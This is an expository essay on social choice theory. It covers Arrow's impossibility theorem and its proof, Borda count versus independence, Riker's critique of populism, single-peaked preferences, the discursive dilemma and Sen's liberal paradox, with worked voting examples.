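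A relativist can reply that she values tolerance, and that by her standard the missionaries are wrong. This is consistent, but her tolerance comes from her values, not her relativism. A relativist who valued conquest would be just as consistent. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) suggests that only nihilism leads to something like the tolerance relativists hoped for. But nihilism doesn't make tolerance a duty either, since it rejects all moral duties.

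Williams later defended a limited "relativism of distance". He thought we need not judge a whole way of life, such as a medieval samurai's, if we have no real option of living it. *Bernard Williams on the History of Ethical Views and Practices* notes that he applied this only to fairly large systems of belief. He did not extend it to people who must live under the same laws, and they are usually the ones who need to combine their rankings.

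Critics also complain that if relativism is true, anything goes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* gives the example that slavery is just according to the norms of a slave society. This is a serious problem for the kind of relativism that makes truth depend on the speaker's group, because a slave owner who called slavery just may then have spoken truly. MacFarlane's kind does better, because someone who opposes slavery can say that the slave owner spoke falsely, though she can't say that he went wrong by his own standard.

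### What a combined ranking would be

Suppose Ana ranks three options A, C, B and Ben ranks them B, A, C. The Borda count gives A three points, B two and C one. The combined ranking is A, B, C, which is neither Ana's nor Ben's.

For a simple subjectivist, the combined ranking is a fact about the two people, like their average height. Anyone can check that the Borda count puts B above C. But if Ana said "B is better than C", she would be misreporting her own ranking.

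A relativist of MacFarlane's kind can treat the combined ranking as one more standpoint. MacFarlane treats a taste as a standard that determines a scale, much as the standard kilogram does for weight, and he allows that the relevant taste may sometimes be shared by a group. A group could in principle use a standard that none of its members holds. A is better than B, and B is better than C, relative to the combined ranking. But this standpoint has no authority over Ana's or Ben's unless Ana and Ben give it some. A majority cycle could not be such a standard, because it doesn't determine a scale.

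On Harman's view, no one is morally required to follow the combined ranking until the members of the group intend to follow it. They might never intend to, since powerful members could expect to gain more from bargaining than from a rule that counts everyone equally. An expressivist would say that anyone who calls the ranking the right one is endorsing it.

If Ana and Ben disagree but neither is mistaken, combining their rankings can't correct errors, as combining votes can for Condorcet's jurors. The combined ranking can still be a compromise. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* separates morality as what one should value from morality as cooperation and compromise. A group may need a compromise even if there are no facts about what everyone should value.

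Someone also has to choose the rule. Suppose three people rank the options A, B, C and two people rank them B, C, A. Majority voting puts A first, because three of the five prefer it to each rival. The Borda count gives A six points, B seven and C two, so B comes first. Both rules produce an ordering here, so consistency can't decide between them. A supporter of majority voting thinks three people should prevail over two. A supporter of the Borda count thinks it matters that two people rank A last and nobody ranks B last.

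These are judgments about fairness, and relativists think they too are true only from a standpoint. They think the same of the judgment that everyone's ranking should count, not just those of Hume's good judges. Ana and Ben could vote on which rule to use, but they would need a rule for counting that vote. At some point they have to accept a rule without voting on it.

### Two separate questions

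Whether values rank independently of any standpoint is a question in metaethics, the study of what evaluative claims mean and whether any are true. The answer does not affect whether a rule gives an ordering for a particular profile, or list of rankings. That follows logically from the rule and the profile, and the profile is the same whichever metaethical theory is correct.

Subjectivism therefore doesn't make aggregation incoherent. Ana and Ben's Borda ranking is complete and transitive even if there is no fact about which option is really best.

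Realism doesn't make the majority's preferences coherent either. Suppose that liberty really outranks equality, and equality outranks security. The realist then has an ordering of values, but it doesn't come from the votes. In the opening example, if A, B and C stand for these values, person 1 ranks them correctly and the other two are mistaken. But a majority still prefers security to liberty, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

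Metaethics could still affect which preference profiles occur. Wei Dai describes one possibility in which most intelligent beings discover facts about what everyone should prefer. Their rankings would then be similar and easy to combine. In another, no such facts exist, and people reach different conclusions on reflection depending on which argument they met first or whether they had coffee beforehand. But people can also agree because of a shared upbringing or evolutionary history, so a profile that is easy to combine wouldn't show that realism is true.

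## Arrow's theorem: no acceptable rule turns every set of rankings into an ordering

Majority voting turns some sets of rankings into an ordering and others into a cycle. Condorcet, Borda and their successors looked for something better by studying how particular voting rules behave. Arrow instead listed the properties an acceptable rule should have and proved that no rule has all of them when there are three or more options.

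### Five conditions that no rule can meet together

Suppose that a finite number of people each have an ordering of the same options, and that there are at least three options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Arrow's conditions on an aggregation rule in the form that is now standard:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- Collective ordering: the result is always complete and transitive.
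- Unanimity: for all *x* and *y*, if everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the result puts *x* strictly above *y*.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: for all *x* and *y*, if each person ranks *x* against *y* the same way in two profiles, then the results for those two profiles also rank *x* against *y* the same way.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person such that, for all *x* and *y* and in every profile, the result puts *x* strictly above *y* whenever that person strictly prefers *x* to *y*.

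Arrow's theorem is that no rule satisfies all five.

Independence is the hardest of these to grasp. Compare the opening profile with another one:

| | Opening profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| Person 2 | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| Person 3 | C, A, B | B, C, A |

The two profiles differ only in B's position. In both, person 1 prefers A to C and the other two prefer C to A, so a rule that satisfies independence must rank A and C the same way each time.

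It is easy to satisfy any four of the conditions. With three or more people, each of these rules breaks just one:

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Copy person 1's ranking | Non-dictatorship |
| List the options alphabetically | Unanimity |
| Hold a majority vote on each pair | Collective ordering (it can produce a cycle) |
| Rank one option above another only if everyone does | Collective ordering (it leaves gaps) |
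| Borda count | Independence |

### Why the conditions conflict

The proof takes any rule that satisfies the first four conditions and shows that it must have a dictator.

A group is decisive for A over B if the result ranks A above B whenever all the group's members prefer A to B, regardless of what everyone else prefers. A group is decisive overall if this holds for every pair of options. By unanimity, the group consisting of everybody is decisive. A dictator is a decisive group of one. The proof first shows that if a group prevails on one pair of options when everyone else has the opposite preference, it is decisive for every pair. It then shows that any decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group.

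For the first part, suppose there is a profile in which everyone in a group G prefers A to B, everyone outside G prefers B to A, and the result puts A above B. By independence, the result also puts A above B in every other profile that divides people in the same way over A and B. Now take any profile in which everyone in G prefers A to C, whatever the others think about A and C. Change only the position of B, placing it between A and C in the rankings of G's members and at the top of everyone else's.

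1. Everyone in G prefers A to B and everyone else prefers B to A, so the result puts A above B.
2. Everyone prefers B to C, so by unanimity the result puts B above C.
3. By transitivity, the result puts A above C.
4. Moving B changed nobody's ranking of A against C. By independence, the result already put A above C before the move.

So G is decisive for A over C. A similar argument shows that G is decisive for C over B. In any profile where all of G prefer C to B, we can place A between them in the rankings of G's members and at the bottom of everyone else's. Everyone then prefers C to A, and because G is decisive for A over B, the result ranks A above B. It therefore ranks C above B.

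G therefore remains decisive when we replace either option in the pair with a third. By replacing one option at a time, we can get from any pair to any other. We can even reverse a pair, going from A over B to A over C, then to B over C, then to B over A. So G is decisive for every pair.

For the second part, take a decisive group with at least two members and split it into two smaller groups, G1 and G2. Unrestricted domain allows us to give them any rankings we like, so give them Condorcet's:

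| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | C |
| G2 | B | C | A |
| Everyone else | C | A | B |

G1 and G2 both prefer B to C, and together they are decisive, so the result puts B above C. There are now two possibilities.

- The result puts A above C. Only G1 prefers A to C, and everyone else prefers C to A. By the first part of the proof, G1 is decisive.
- The result does not put A above C. By completeness, C is then at least as good as A. Since B is above C, transitivity puts B above A. Only G2 prefers B to A, so G2 is decisive.

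Either way, a smaller group is decisive. We can keep splitting the decisive group in the same way, and because the number of people is finite, we eventually reach a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

In Condorcet's example, majority voting produces a cycle because different pairs of people win different contests. The proof shows that a similar problem affects any rule that compares options two at a time and divides the power to decide contests among several people. For some profile, the results of those contests won't form an ordering. A rule can rule out this failure only by giving one person all of the power.

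### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem still allows many profiles to produce a coherent ordering. When three people rank three options without ties, majority voting produces a cycle in only 12 of the 216 possible profiles, though this count doesn't measure how often real groups have such preferences. The Borda count never produces a cycle, but it violates independence. Detecting the violation requires comparing two profiles, because independence restricts how their results can differ.

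Arrow's theorem does not show that all rules are equally bad. Copying person 1's ranking and using the Borda count each break one condition, but copying person 1's ranking ignores everyone else. Arrow called his conditions value judgments, and people can reasonably think some matter more than others.

One could weaken the demand for an ordering. Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that if ties need not be transitive, some rules meet all of Arrow's other conditions. But Allan Gibbard then proved that every such rule is an oligarchy, meaning that some group gets its way whenever its members agree, and each member can prevent the result from going strictly against them. If the group has only one member, that person is a dictator. If it includes everybody, nobody has special power, but a single objector can turn any comparison into a tie.

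One could also give up unrestricted domain. Arrow imposed it because the group chooses its rule before it knows its members' rankings, but he accepted that the rule need not handle rankings we know in advance will not occur. For example, if everyone sharing a pie is selfish, no one will rank a smaller slice for themselves above a larger one.

On a smaller domain, the word "dictator" can be misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three that decides by majority vote. One member, Zelig, has no views of his own and adopts those of whoever sits next to him. The two always form a majority, so the committee always prefers what Zelig prefers. He is therefore a dictator by Arrow's definition, even though he only follows his neighbour.

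### Riker on the will of the people

William Riker drew a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982). By "populism" he meant the view that voting reveals what the people want and that governments ought to act on it. Ingham quotes Riker's verdict that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty" in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (2013).

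Riker argued that even an all-knowing observer, whom he called Zeus, could not predict a group's choice from its members' true preferences without also knowing the voting rule. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014), in *Empirical social choice*, retells one of Riker's real cases, in which scientists ranked possible sets of trajectories for a spacecraft. Of four ways of combining the rankings, two selected one set and two selected another. Choosing the set with the most first places would have selected a third.

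*Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding 2006) describes Riker's attack on two forms of populism. The strong form holds that there is one correct way to represent the people's preferences, which Riker thought Arrow's theorem ruled out. In the weak form, the people adopt a reasonable rule, such as the Borda count, and agree to call its result their will. Riker objected that voters can lie about their preferences and chairs can arrange the agenda, so we can never tell whether a result is what honest voting would have produced.

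His other support came from the political scientist Richard McKelvey, who studied majority voting on options that differ in more than one respect, such as budgets that divide money between schools, roads and hospitals. McKelvey assumed that each person has an ideal option and prefers whatever is closer to it. In 1976 he proved that if every such option loses to some other in a majority vote, a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other. The person who sets the agenda can therefore bring about any outcome if people vote sincerely.

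In an invented example of how bad this can get, three people vote on how to pay out a fund of 99 dollars. Each cares only about their own share, and a proposal may leave some of the money unspent.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Who prefers it to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33 | 33 | 33 | |
| First vote | 0 | 40 | 40 | Persons 2 and 3 |
| Second vote | 1 | 41 | 0 | Persons 1 and 2 |
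| Third vote | 2 | 0 | 1 | Persons 1 and 3 |

Each proposal wins by two votes to one, and after three votes everyone is worse off than at the start.

Ingham explains that when options differ along several dimensions, McKelvey's condition, that every option loses to some other in a majority vote, almost always holds, at least if people like compromises between an option and one they find at least as good. If a profile does have a Condorcet winner, an arbitrarily small change in people's preferences can remove it. This is because people can trade concessions on one dimension for gains on another. For example, if I care less about roads and you care less about schools, I can give way on roads and you on schools, and together with a few others we can outvote the present budget, whatever it is.

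McKelvey's theorem shows that a path exists but doesn't predict that anyone will take it. The political theorist Gerry Mackie (not J. L. Mackie, who argued for nihilism) replied to Riker in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that laboratory committees settle on an outcome instead of cycling. Ingham thinks this misses the point, because a cycle in people's preferences is a fact about what they want, even if they vote only once. A majority would still prefer another option to the one the committee chose.

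Riker was right that the choice often depends on the rule as well as on the voters, but it doesn't follow that the people never have a will. If 100 people all rank A above B above C, every rule that respects unanimity gives that ranking, and it would be strange to say that it isn't what they want. Riker must also assume that a group has a will only if some rule could meet all of Arrow's conditions for every set of rankings its members might have had, and Arrow's theorem gives no reason to believe that. His point about manipulation has a similar weakness. Dowding reports Gerry Mackie's complaint that Riker moves from "sometimes we cannot be sure that nobody manipulated the result" to "we can never be sure", and grants that Riker sometimes reasons this way. Riker's argument is much stronger for a disputed choice among several options than for a landslide between two.

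Riker kept a modest defence of democracy, which he called liberalism. He held that elections let voters remove bad officials, and that fear of removal restrains officials, even though elections don't express a popular will. Gerry Mackie objects that if results are arbitrary, elections remove officials at random and so don't restrain them. Dowding answers that by "arbitrary" Riker meant that a result need not reflect the true structure of people's preferences, not that it is random. Officials then have a reason to behave as long as bad ones are more likely to lose. This rescues Riker's liberalism, but it requires election results to carry some information about what voters want.

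### A hundred people and three options

People who want to escape from Arrow's theorem most often give up independence. Suppose that 100 people have these rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 people | A | B | C |
| 45 people | B | C | A |

A beats B by 55 votes to 45, and beats C by 55 to 45, so A is the Condorcet winner. With one point for each rival placed below, the Borda count gives:

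| | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| B | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| C | 0 | 45 | 45 |

B comes first. (A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all of these people's pairwise comparisons would also give B the highest score.) If we remove C, each person has one point to give, so A gets 55 and B gets 45. A now comes first, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

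Arrow's condition compares two profiles of the same options, so strictly speaking it is not about removing one. Arrow blurred this difference when he defended the condition with the case of a candidate who dies after the vote, since everyone's preferences could stay the same. But the Borda count also violates the condition as Arrow stated it. Suppose C stays and the 45 people move it to the bottom, ranking B, A, C. A now gets 155 points, B gets 145 and C gets none. The order of A and B has reversed, although nobody has reversed it in their own ranking.

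### The case for independence

All 100 people rank C below B, but A would have won without C. B's supporters can therefore win under the Borda count by proposing a second-rate version of B that nobody wants. A's supporters will rank it just below B, while B's supporters will rank it between B and A. Under a rule that satisfies independence, B's supporters would gain nothing by doing this.

Voters can also exploit the Borda count by lying. If 36 of A's 55 supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B drops to 109 points, C rises to 81, and A wins with 110. Borda reportedly answered such objections by saying that his scheme was for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, who recommended the same method centuries earlier, wanted voters to swear an oath first. The political scientist Iain McLean argues that without independence there is "gross manipulability". Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite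 proved in the 1970s that if a rule picks a single winner and any of three or more options can win, it is either dictatorial or sometimes gives voters a reason to lie. So critics can say that the Borda count is easier to manipulate than other rules, but not that another non-dictatorial rule of this kind would always make honesty the best strategy.

Spoilers provide a third argument. The economist Eric Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, illustrates them with invented figures for the 2016 Republican primaries:

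| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |
| 35% | Kasich | Trump | Rubio |

Under plurality rule, which counts only first choices, Trump wins with 40%. But 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump, and Kasich loses only because Rubio takes some of his support. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio to third place, Kasich would have 60% of the first choices. Independence requires a rule to rank Kasich and Trump the same way in both cases, so any sensible rule that satisfies it would put Kasich ahead.

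Arrow himself later argued that we can observe people's preferences only among the options a society can actually choose, so a decision should not rest on any others. This explains why it shouldn't matter how Americans in 2000 would have ranked Abraham Lincoln. But Arrow's condition also requires that the ranking of Al Gore against George W. Bush not depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader. Gerry Mackie points out that Nader was on the ballot, so voters' preferences about him were as relevant and as observable as any others.

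Independence only forbids a rule from changing its verdict on one pair of options because someone has changed their mind about a third. Critics sometimes blame it for a stronger requirement, that nothing but preferences may count. Suppose Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and we ask whether to take some money from Peter and give it to Paul. Then suppose that Paul is the rich one, and ask the same question. In both cases Paul wants the transfer and Peter does not, so a rule that looks only at preferences would have to treat the two cases alike. Independence allows a rule to approve the first transfer and reject the second, because the two cases involve different pairs of options.

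### The case against independence

The 45 people in the profile above put C between B and A, while the 55 put nothing between A and B. This may mean that the 45 care more about the choice between A and B than the 55 do, but a rule that satisfies independence cannot use this evidence.

Maskin makes this idea precise by imagining a spectator who knows how a person ranks A, B and C but has no prior information that distinguishes the options. Suppose the person gives the three options scores of 9, 6 and 2, in some order. The gap between A and B is 7 if C ranks between them (9 and 2), 3 if C ranks last (9 and 6), and 4 if C ranks first (6 and 2). For any three different scores, the gap between the highest and lowest is larger than either of the other two gaps. So on average, the spectator should expect a stronger preference between two options when a third ranks between them.

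Maskin therefore weakens Arrow's condition. In his version, a rule must rank *x* and *y* the same way in two profiles if each person

1. ranks *x* against *y* the same way in both, and
2. places the same number of other options between *x* and *y* in both.

The Borda count satisfies this, because the difference between the points a person gives *x* and *y* depends only on their order and how many options lie between them. Plurality rule still fails it. Rubio's supporters never place him between Kasich and Trump, so moving him from first place to third should not change how those two rank against each other, but under plurality rule it does.

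Maskin then proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies his weakened condition, unrestricted domain, and five other conditions. The rule must treat all people alike and all options alike, and it must respond when an option rises in someone's ranking. If separate groups each arrive at the same strict ranking, the top option in that ranking must also come first when the groups are combined. The rule must also be continuous, meaning roughly that tiny shifts in the population don't make the result jump. His proof treats the population as a continuum instead of counting individuals. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite groups by requiring that the rule not be too sensitive to small changes in voters' preferences.

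Condorcet's cycle shows part of the reasoning. Suppose the rule put A above B in the opening profile. If we rename A as B, B as C, and C as A, we get the same three rankings, held by different people. A rule that treats all people equally and all options equally would also have to put B above C and C above A, which is a cycle. So it must rank all three options as tied, as the Borda count does by giving each three points.

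How much this supports the Borda count depends on the spectator's ignorance. Maskin defends assuming this ignorance by saying that a society chooses its rule long before it knows what the options will be. But the people who later propose options do know the rule. If someone adds C because it resembles B, B's supporters rank C next to B because of the resemblance, so their ranking isn't evidence that they dislike A intensely. Maskin says that his condition rules out spoilers, but adding C still changes the winner from A to B. C doesn't count as a spoiler by his definition, because a spoiler must take first places away from another option and nobody ranks C first.

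The Borda count also involves a judgment about how to weigh people against each other. As Maskin notes, it lets one person who puts *x* two places above *y* cancel out two people who put *y* one place above *x*. B wins because 45 people with a gap of two places outweigh 55 with a gap of one, by 90 to 55. The number of places is a crude substitute for the comparable strengths of preference that utilitarians want to add up.

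Other philosophers and economists have also given reasons for looking beyond a pair. Marc Fleurbaey's concerns envy. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. Either of them envies the other if they would prefer to swap baskets. A rule that favours distributions without envy must therefore consider the swapped distribution, even when the choice is only whether to move one apple and one orange from Bob to Ann. Independence forbids this. Ian Little objected in 1952 to any condition that links the results for different profiles. He wrote that if people's tastes change, we have a new world and a new order, and there is no reason for the new order to resemble the old one. This seems right for a single judgment about what would be best, but a constitution has to work for many profiles, and citizens can fairly ask that it treat those profiles consistently.

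Weakening independence doesn't by itself favour the Borda count. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, propose a different weakening, which roughly lets other candidates affect the comparison of two only through majority cycles. This condition and five others single out a method that drops the narrowest majority in each cycle and keeps the rest. The 55-to-45 profile has no cycle, so this method keeps A's victory over B, whereas the Borda count reverses it. The two proposals differ on whether a majority should prevail when a large minority seems to care more, a moral question that neither proof can settle.

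A group can also keep independence if it asks people for grades instead of rankings. Suppose everyone grades each option as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and the group ranks options by their median grade, the middle one when an option's grades are listed from best to worst. With an odd number of people, this satisfies versions of all five conditions, because each option's median depends only on its own grades. Arrow said in 2012 that his theorem did not cover this possibility. But the method works only if people mean the same thing by the grades. Michael Morreau showed that if their standards may differ widely, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and an impossibility closely related to Arrow's returns.

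### Black's escape: rankings along one line

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting always gives an ordering if the number of voters is odd and everyone's ranking is single-peaked along the same line. The line is an arrangement of the options, such as tax rates from low to high. A person's ranking is single-peaked if they like one point on the line best and like options less and less as they move away from it in either direction.

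The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears who share a pot of porridge:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papa | Hot | Warm | Cold |
| Mama | Cold | Warm | Hot |
| Baby | Warm | Hot | Cold |

Warm beats both hot and cold by two to one, and hot beats cold by two to one, so the group's ranking is warm, hot, cold. Warm is the favourite of Baby Bear, who is the median voter because as many bears have favourites colder than his as hotter.

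In general, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. The median voter prefers it to any option on its left, and so does everyone whose own favourite lies at the same point or further right, because for them the other option is further down the same slope. Together they are a majority. The same holds for options on the right. If nobody ties any options, the rankings are still single-peaked along the same line after the winner is removed, so one of the remaining options beats all the others. Repeating this puts all the options in order, with each one beating everything below it.

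With an even number of voters, ties can prevent an ordering. Suppose one person ranks C, A, B and another ranks B, C, A. Both rankings are single-peaked along the line B, C, A. A ties with B, and B ties with C, so in an ordering A would have to be at least as good as C. But both people prefer C to A. Hervé Moulin's work suggests adding an imaginary "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking, so that the number of voters is odd again.

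Condorcet's three rankings are not single-peaked along any line, which Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, recommends checking as an exercise. On any line, one of the three options lies between the other two, and a single-peaked ranking never puts that option last. But each of the three options comes last in one of Condorcet's rankings.

So majority preferences can form a cycle even when the options themselves lie on a line. In Ingham's example, a country can escalate a war, keep fighting at the present level, or end it. Centrists most want to continue at the present level and least want to end the war. Doves most want to end it and least want to escalate. A third group thinks the country should either fight properly or get out, so it ranks escalation first, peace second and the present policy last. That view is reasonable, but it puts the middle option last. If any two of the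 groups together make up a majority, majority preferences form a cycle.

When options differ along several dimensions, there may be no Condorcet winner even if everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal. Legislators with such preferences will have a Condorcet winner if they are choosing a single tax rate, but almost certainly won't if they are dividing a budget three ways. Black's escape is therefore most useful when people agree on a single dimension along which to arrange the options, even if they disagree about which position is best. Citizens who rank liberty, equality and security may not share such a dimension, since none obviously places one of those values between the other two.

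Restricting rankings to single-peaked ones doesn't settle the dispute over independence either. The 55-to-45 profile is single-peaked along the line A, B, C, and majority voting gives an ordering with A first. Across single-peaked profiles without such ties, majority voting also satisfies Arrow's other conditions, including independence. A supporter of the Borda count can accept all this and still think B would be the better choice.

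## Combining judgements and respecting rights: two further contradictions

Arrow's theorem applies only when there are three or more options. But people who argue about values usually give reasons for their verdicts, and a group that tries to adopt both the reasons and the verdict can contradict itself even on a yes-or-no question.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three people are deciding whether to ban a dangerous sport. They agree that they should ban it if it does serious harm and serious harm justifies a ban, and not otherwise. Each judges three claims:

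| | This practice does serious harm | Serious harm justifies a ban | It should be banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Person 2 thinks adults may take serious risks if they choose to. Person 3 would ban the sport if it were very harmful, but thinks the injuries are mostly minor. Each person is consistent, yet the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. This can happen because a different majority accepts each premise, and only person 1 belongs to both.

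Legal scholars noticed the problem first, in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, retell a case in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Two find that there was a valid contract, and two find that the defendant did something such a contract would forbid, but only one finds both. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that reasons together about connected questions.

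Another of their examples is more extreme. The workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective, and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers denies a different one of these claims and accepts the other two. Every claim therefore wins by two votes to one, although all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

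### List and Pettit's theorem

Other rules have the same problem as majority voting. List and Pettit consider groups of two or more people who judge at least two logically independent claims, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and the negations of all these. They assume that each person's judgments are complete (for each claim, the person accepts either it or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the person also accepts any claim under consideration that follows from the ones they accept). They want the group's judgments to have these three properties too, and they place three conditions on the rule:

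- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people exchange their sets of judgments.
- Systematicity: whether the group accepts a claim depends only on which people accept it, and in the same way for every claim and every profile.

Their theorem is that no rule satisfies all of these requirements.

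The three-person example above shows why. Let P be the claim about harm and Q the claim that harm justifies a ban. Persons 1 and 2 accept P, persons 1 and 3 accept Q, and persons 2 and 3 accept "not both P and Q". Each claim has two supporters. Anonymity and systematicity imply that only the number of supporters matters, so the group must accept all three claims or none.

1. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself.
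2. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". But P follows from that, so the group must accept P after all.

The argument extends to any larger odd number of people. We can add the extra people in pairs, with one member of each pair accepting both P and Q and the other rejecting both, which gives each of the three claims one more supporter. If the number is even, let half the people accept "P and Q" and half reject it. The group must then accept both that claim and its negation, or neither.

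These conditions are in some ways stronger than Arrow's. Anonymity rules out any inequality between people, while Arrow only rules out a dictator. Systematicity includes a kind of independence, but it also requires the group to treat different claims alike. List and Pettit admit that this is demanding. A group might reasonably want doctors' opinions to carry more weight on injuries than on the limits of the law. But the theorem does not need a unanimity condition, and it covers even odd rules, such as accepting whatever a minority believes.

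Condorcet's cycle has a similar structure. A ranking is a set of claims, such as "A is better than B", and in a cycle the majority accepts claims that cannot all be true. So asking people for reasons instead of rankings doesn't remove the risk of incoherence, and can even introduce it into a choice between two options.

### What the escapes sacrifice

The group could vote on the premises and accept whatever follows from the results. It would then ban the sport, against the wishes of two of the three. In the company, the same method would impose a pay sacrifice that nobody supports. People may also vote insincerely. Person 2, for example, could prevent the ban by pretending to think the sport harmless.

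The group also has to agree on which claims are the premises. List and Pettit point out that this depends on people's views about what matters most. Someone may be surer that a ban would be wrong than of any general principle about harm, and so reason backwards from the verdict. If the group votes on whether the sport does serious harm and whether to ban it, it will say yes to the first and no to the second. It must then conclude that serious harm does not justify a ban, even though a majority believes it does. The decision about the sport therefore depends on which two of the three claims the group votes on.

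Voting on the conclusion alone follows the majority's opposition to the ban, but leaves the group without an explanation for its decision. Pigozzi, Slavkovik and van der Torre point out in *A complete conclusion-based procedure for judgment aggregation* that this method combines people's conclusions but not their premises. Friends choosing a restaurant may not need an explanation, but a court has to give reasons that people can apply to later cases.

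A group that votes only on conclusions can also become inconsistent over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes by majority in January to promise lower taxes and in June to promise more defence spending. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. If the party also refuses to borrow, its earlier conclusions become premises that require cuts, but a majority may still oppose those cuts.

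Both methods give up systematicity, because they treat premises and conclusions differently. A third method treats all the claims alike but doesn't judge them separately. It picks the consistent set of answers that has the fewest total disagreements with people's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces such "distance-based" procedures to methods for merging several sets of beliefs. In the three-person case, the answers of persons 1, 2 and 3 tie with four disagreements each, much as the Borda count ties all three options in Condorcet's cycle.

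An invented group of eleven shows what this method sacrifices:

| | This practice does serious harm | Serious harm justifies a ban | It should be banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 people | Yes | No | No |
| 3 people | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 8 to 3 | Yes, 6 to 5 | No, 8 to 3 |

The majority answers are again inconsistent. The closest consistent set is "yes, no, no", with 12 disagreements, so the method overrules only the narrowest majority. If the three people in the third row become convinced that the sport is harmful, and so come to favour a ban, the closest set becomes "yes, yes, yes", with 10 disagreements. The group has gone from denying that serious harm justifies a ban to accepting it, although nobody has changed their mind about that claim.

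A group can also keep systematicity and demand more than a simple majority. List proved that, with three claims, a group will never contradict itself if it accepts only those that more than two thirds of its members support. Fewer than a third would reject any accepted claim, so at least one member would agree with all the accepted claims, and that member is consistent. But the group's judgements may be incomplete, as in the three-person case, where it would accept none of the claims and none of their negations. List and Pettit warn that a group bound by such a rule could rarely get anything done.

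Restricting the domain works much as it did for Black. Majority voting gives consistent judgements if the number of people is odd and they can be lined up so that, for each claim, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. The person in the middle then agrees with the majority on every claim. The three people deciding about the sport cannot be lined up this way, because each of them disagrees with the other two on one claim.

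The choice between voting on premises and voting on the conclusion depends on whether the group owes anyone an explanation. A court that must justify its rulings has good reason to vote on the premises. Three neighbours who will never need to explain their decision can vote on the conclusion and keep their different reasons to themselves.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Giving up independence allows a group to use the Borda count and avoid Arrow's theorem, but it does not help with the conflict between unanimity and personal liberty that the economist Amartya Sen discovered in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). Sen named the paradox after the Pareto principle, the economists' term for the unanimity condition.

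His example involves two people, Lewd and Prude, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either of them can read it, or neither.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy corrupting Prude with it even more. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he thinks it less dangerous for him to read it than for Lewd to. If each has a say over his own reading, Lewd decides whether "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it", and Prude decides whether "Prude reads it" does.

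1. Lewd would rather read the book than have nobody read it, so his right puts "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it".
2. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so his right puts "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it".
3. Both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so unanimity puts "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it".

The result is a cycle. Sen proved that any rule that satisfies unanimity and gives at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each will produce a cycle for at least one profile.

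The two pairs need not have an option in common. Suppose one person has the final say over W and X, another over Y and Z, and they have these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Z | W | X | Y |
| Second person | X | Y | Z | W |

The first person's right puts W above X, and the second person's puts Y above Z. If everyone prefers X to Y and Z to W, unanimity completes a cycle: W above X, X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above W.

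Sen's contradiction arises within a single profile, so his proof doesn't need the independence condition that Arrow's uses to carry results from one profile to another. Each right makes one comparison depend on one person's preference, but the rule may settle all other comparisons in any way that respects unanimity. The Borda count gives "Prude reads it" three points, "nobody reads it" two, and "Lewd reads it" one. This produces an ordering, but it overrides both Lewd's right and Prude's.

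Accepting a partial ordering doesn't help either. A group can avoid Condorcet's cycle by leaving all three options unranked, but here the two rights and unanimity require it to rank every pair.

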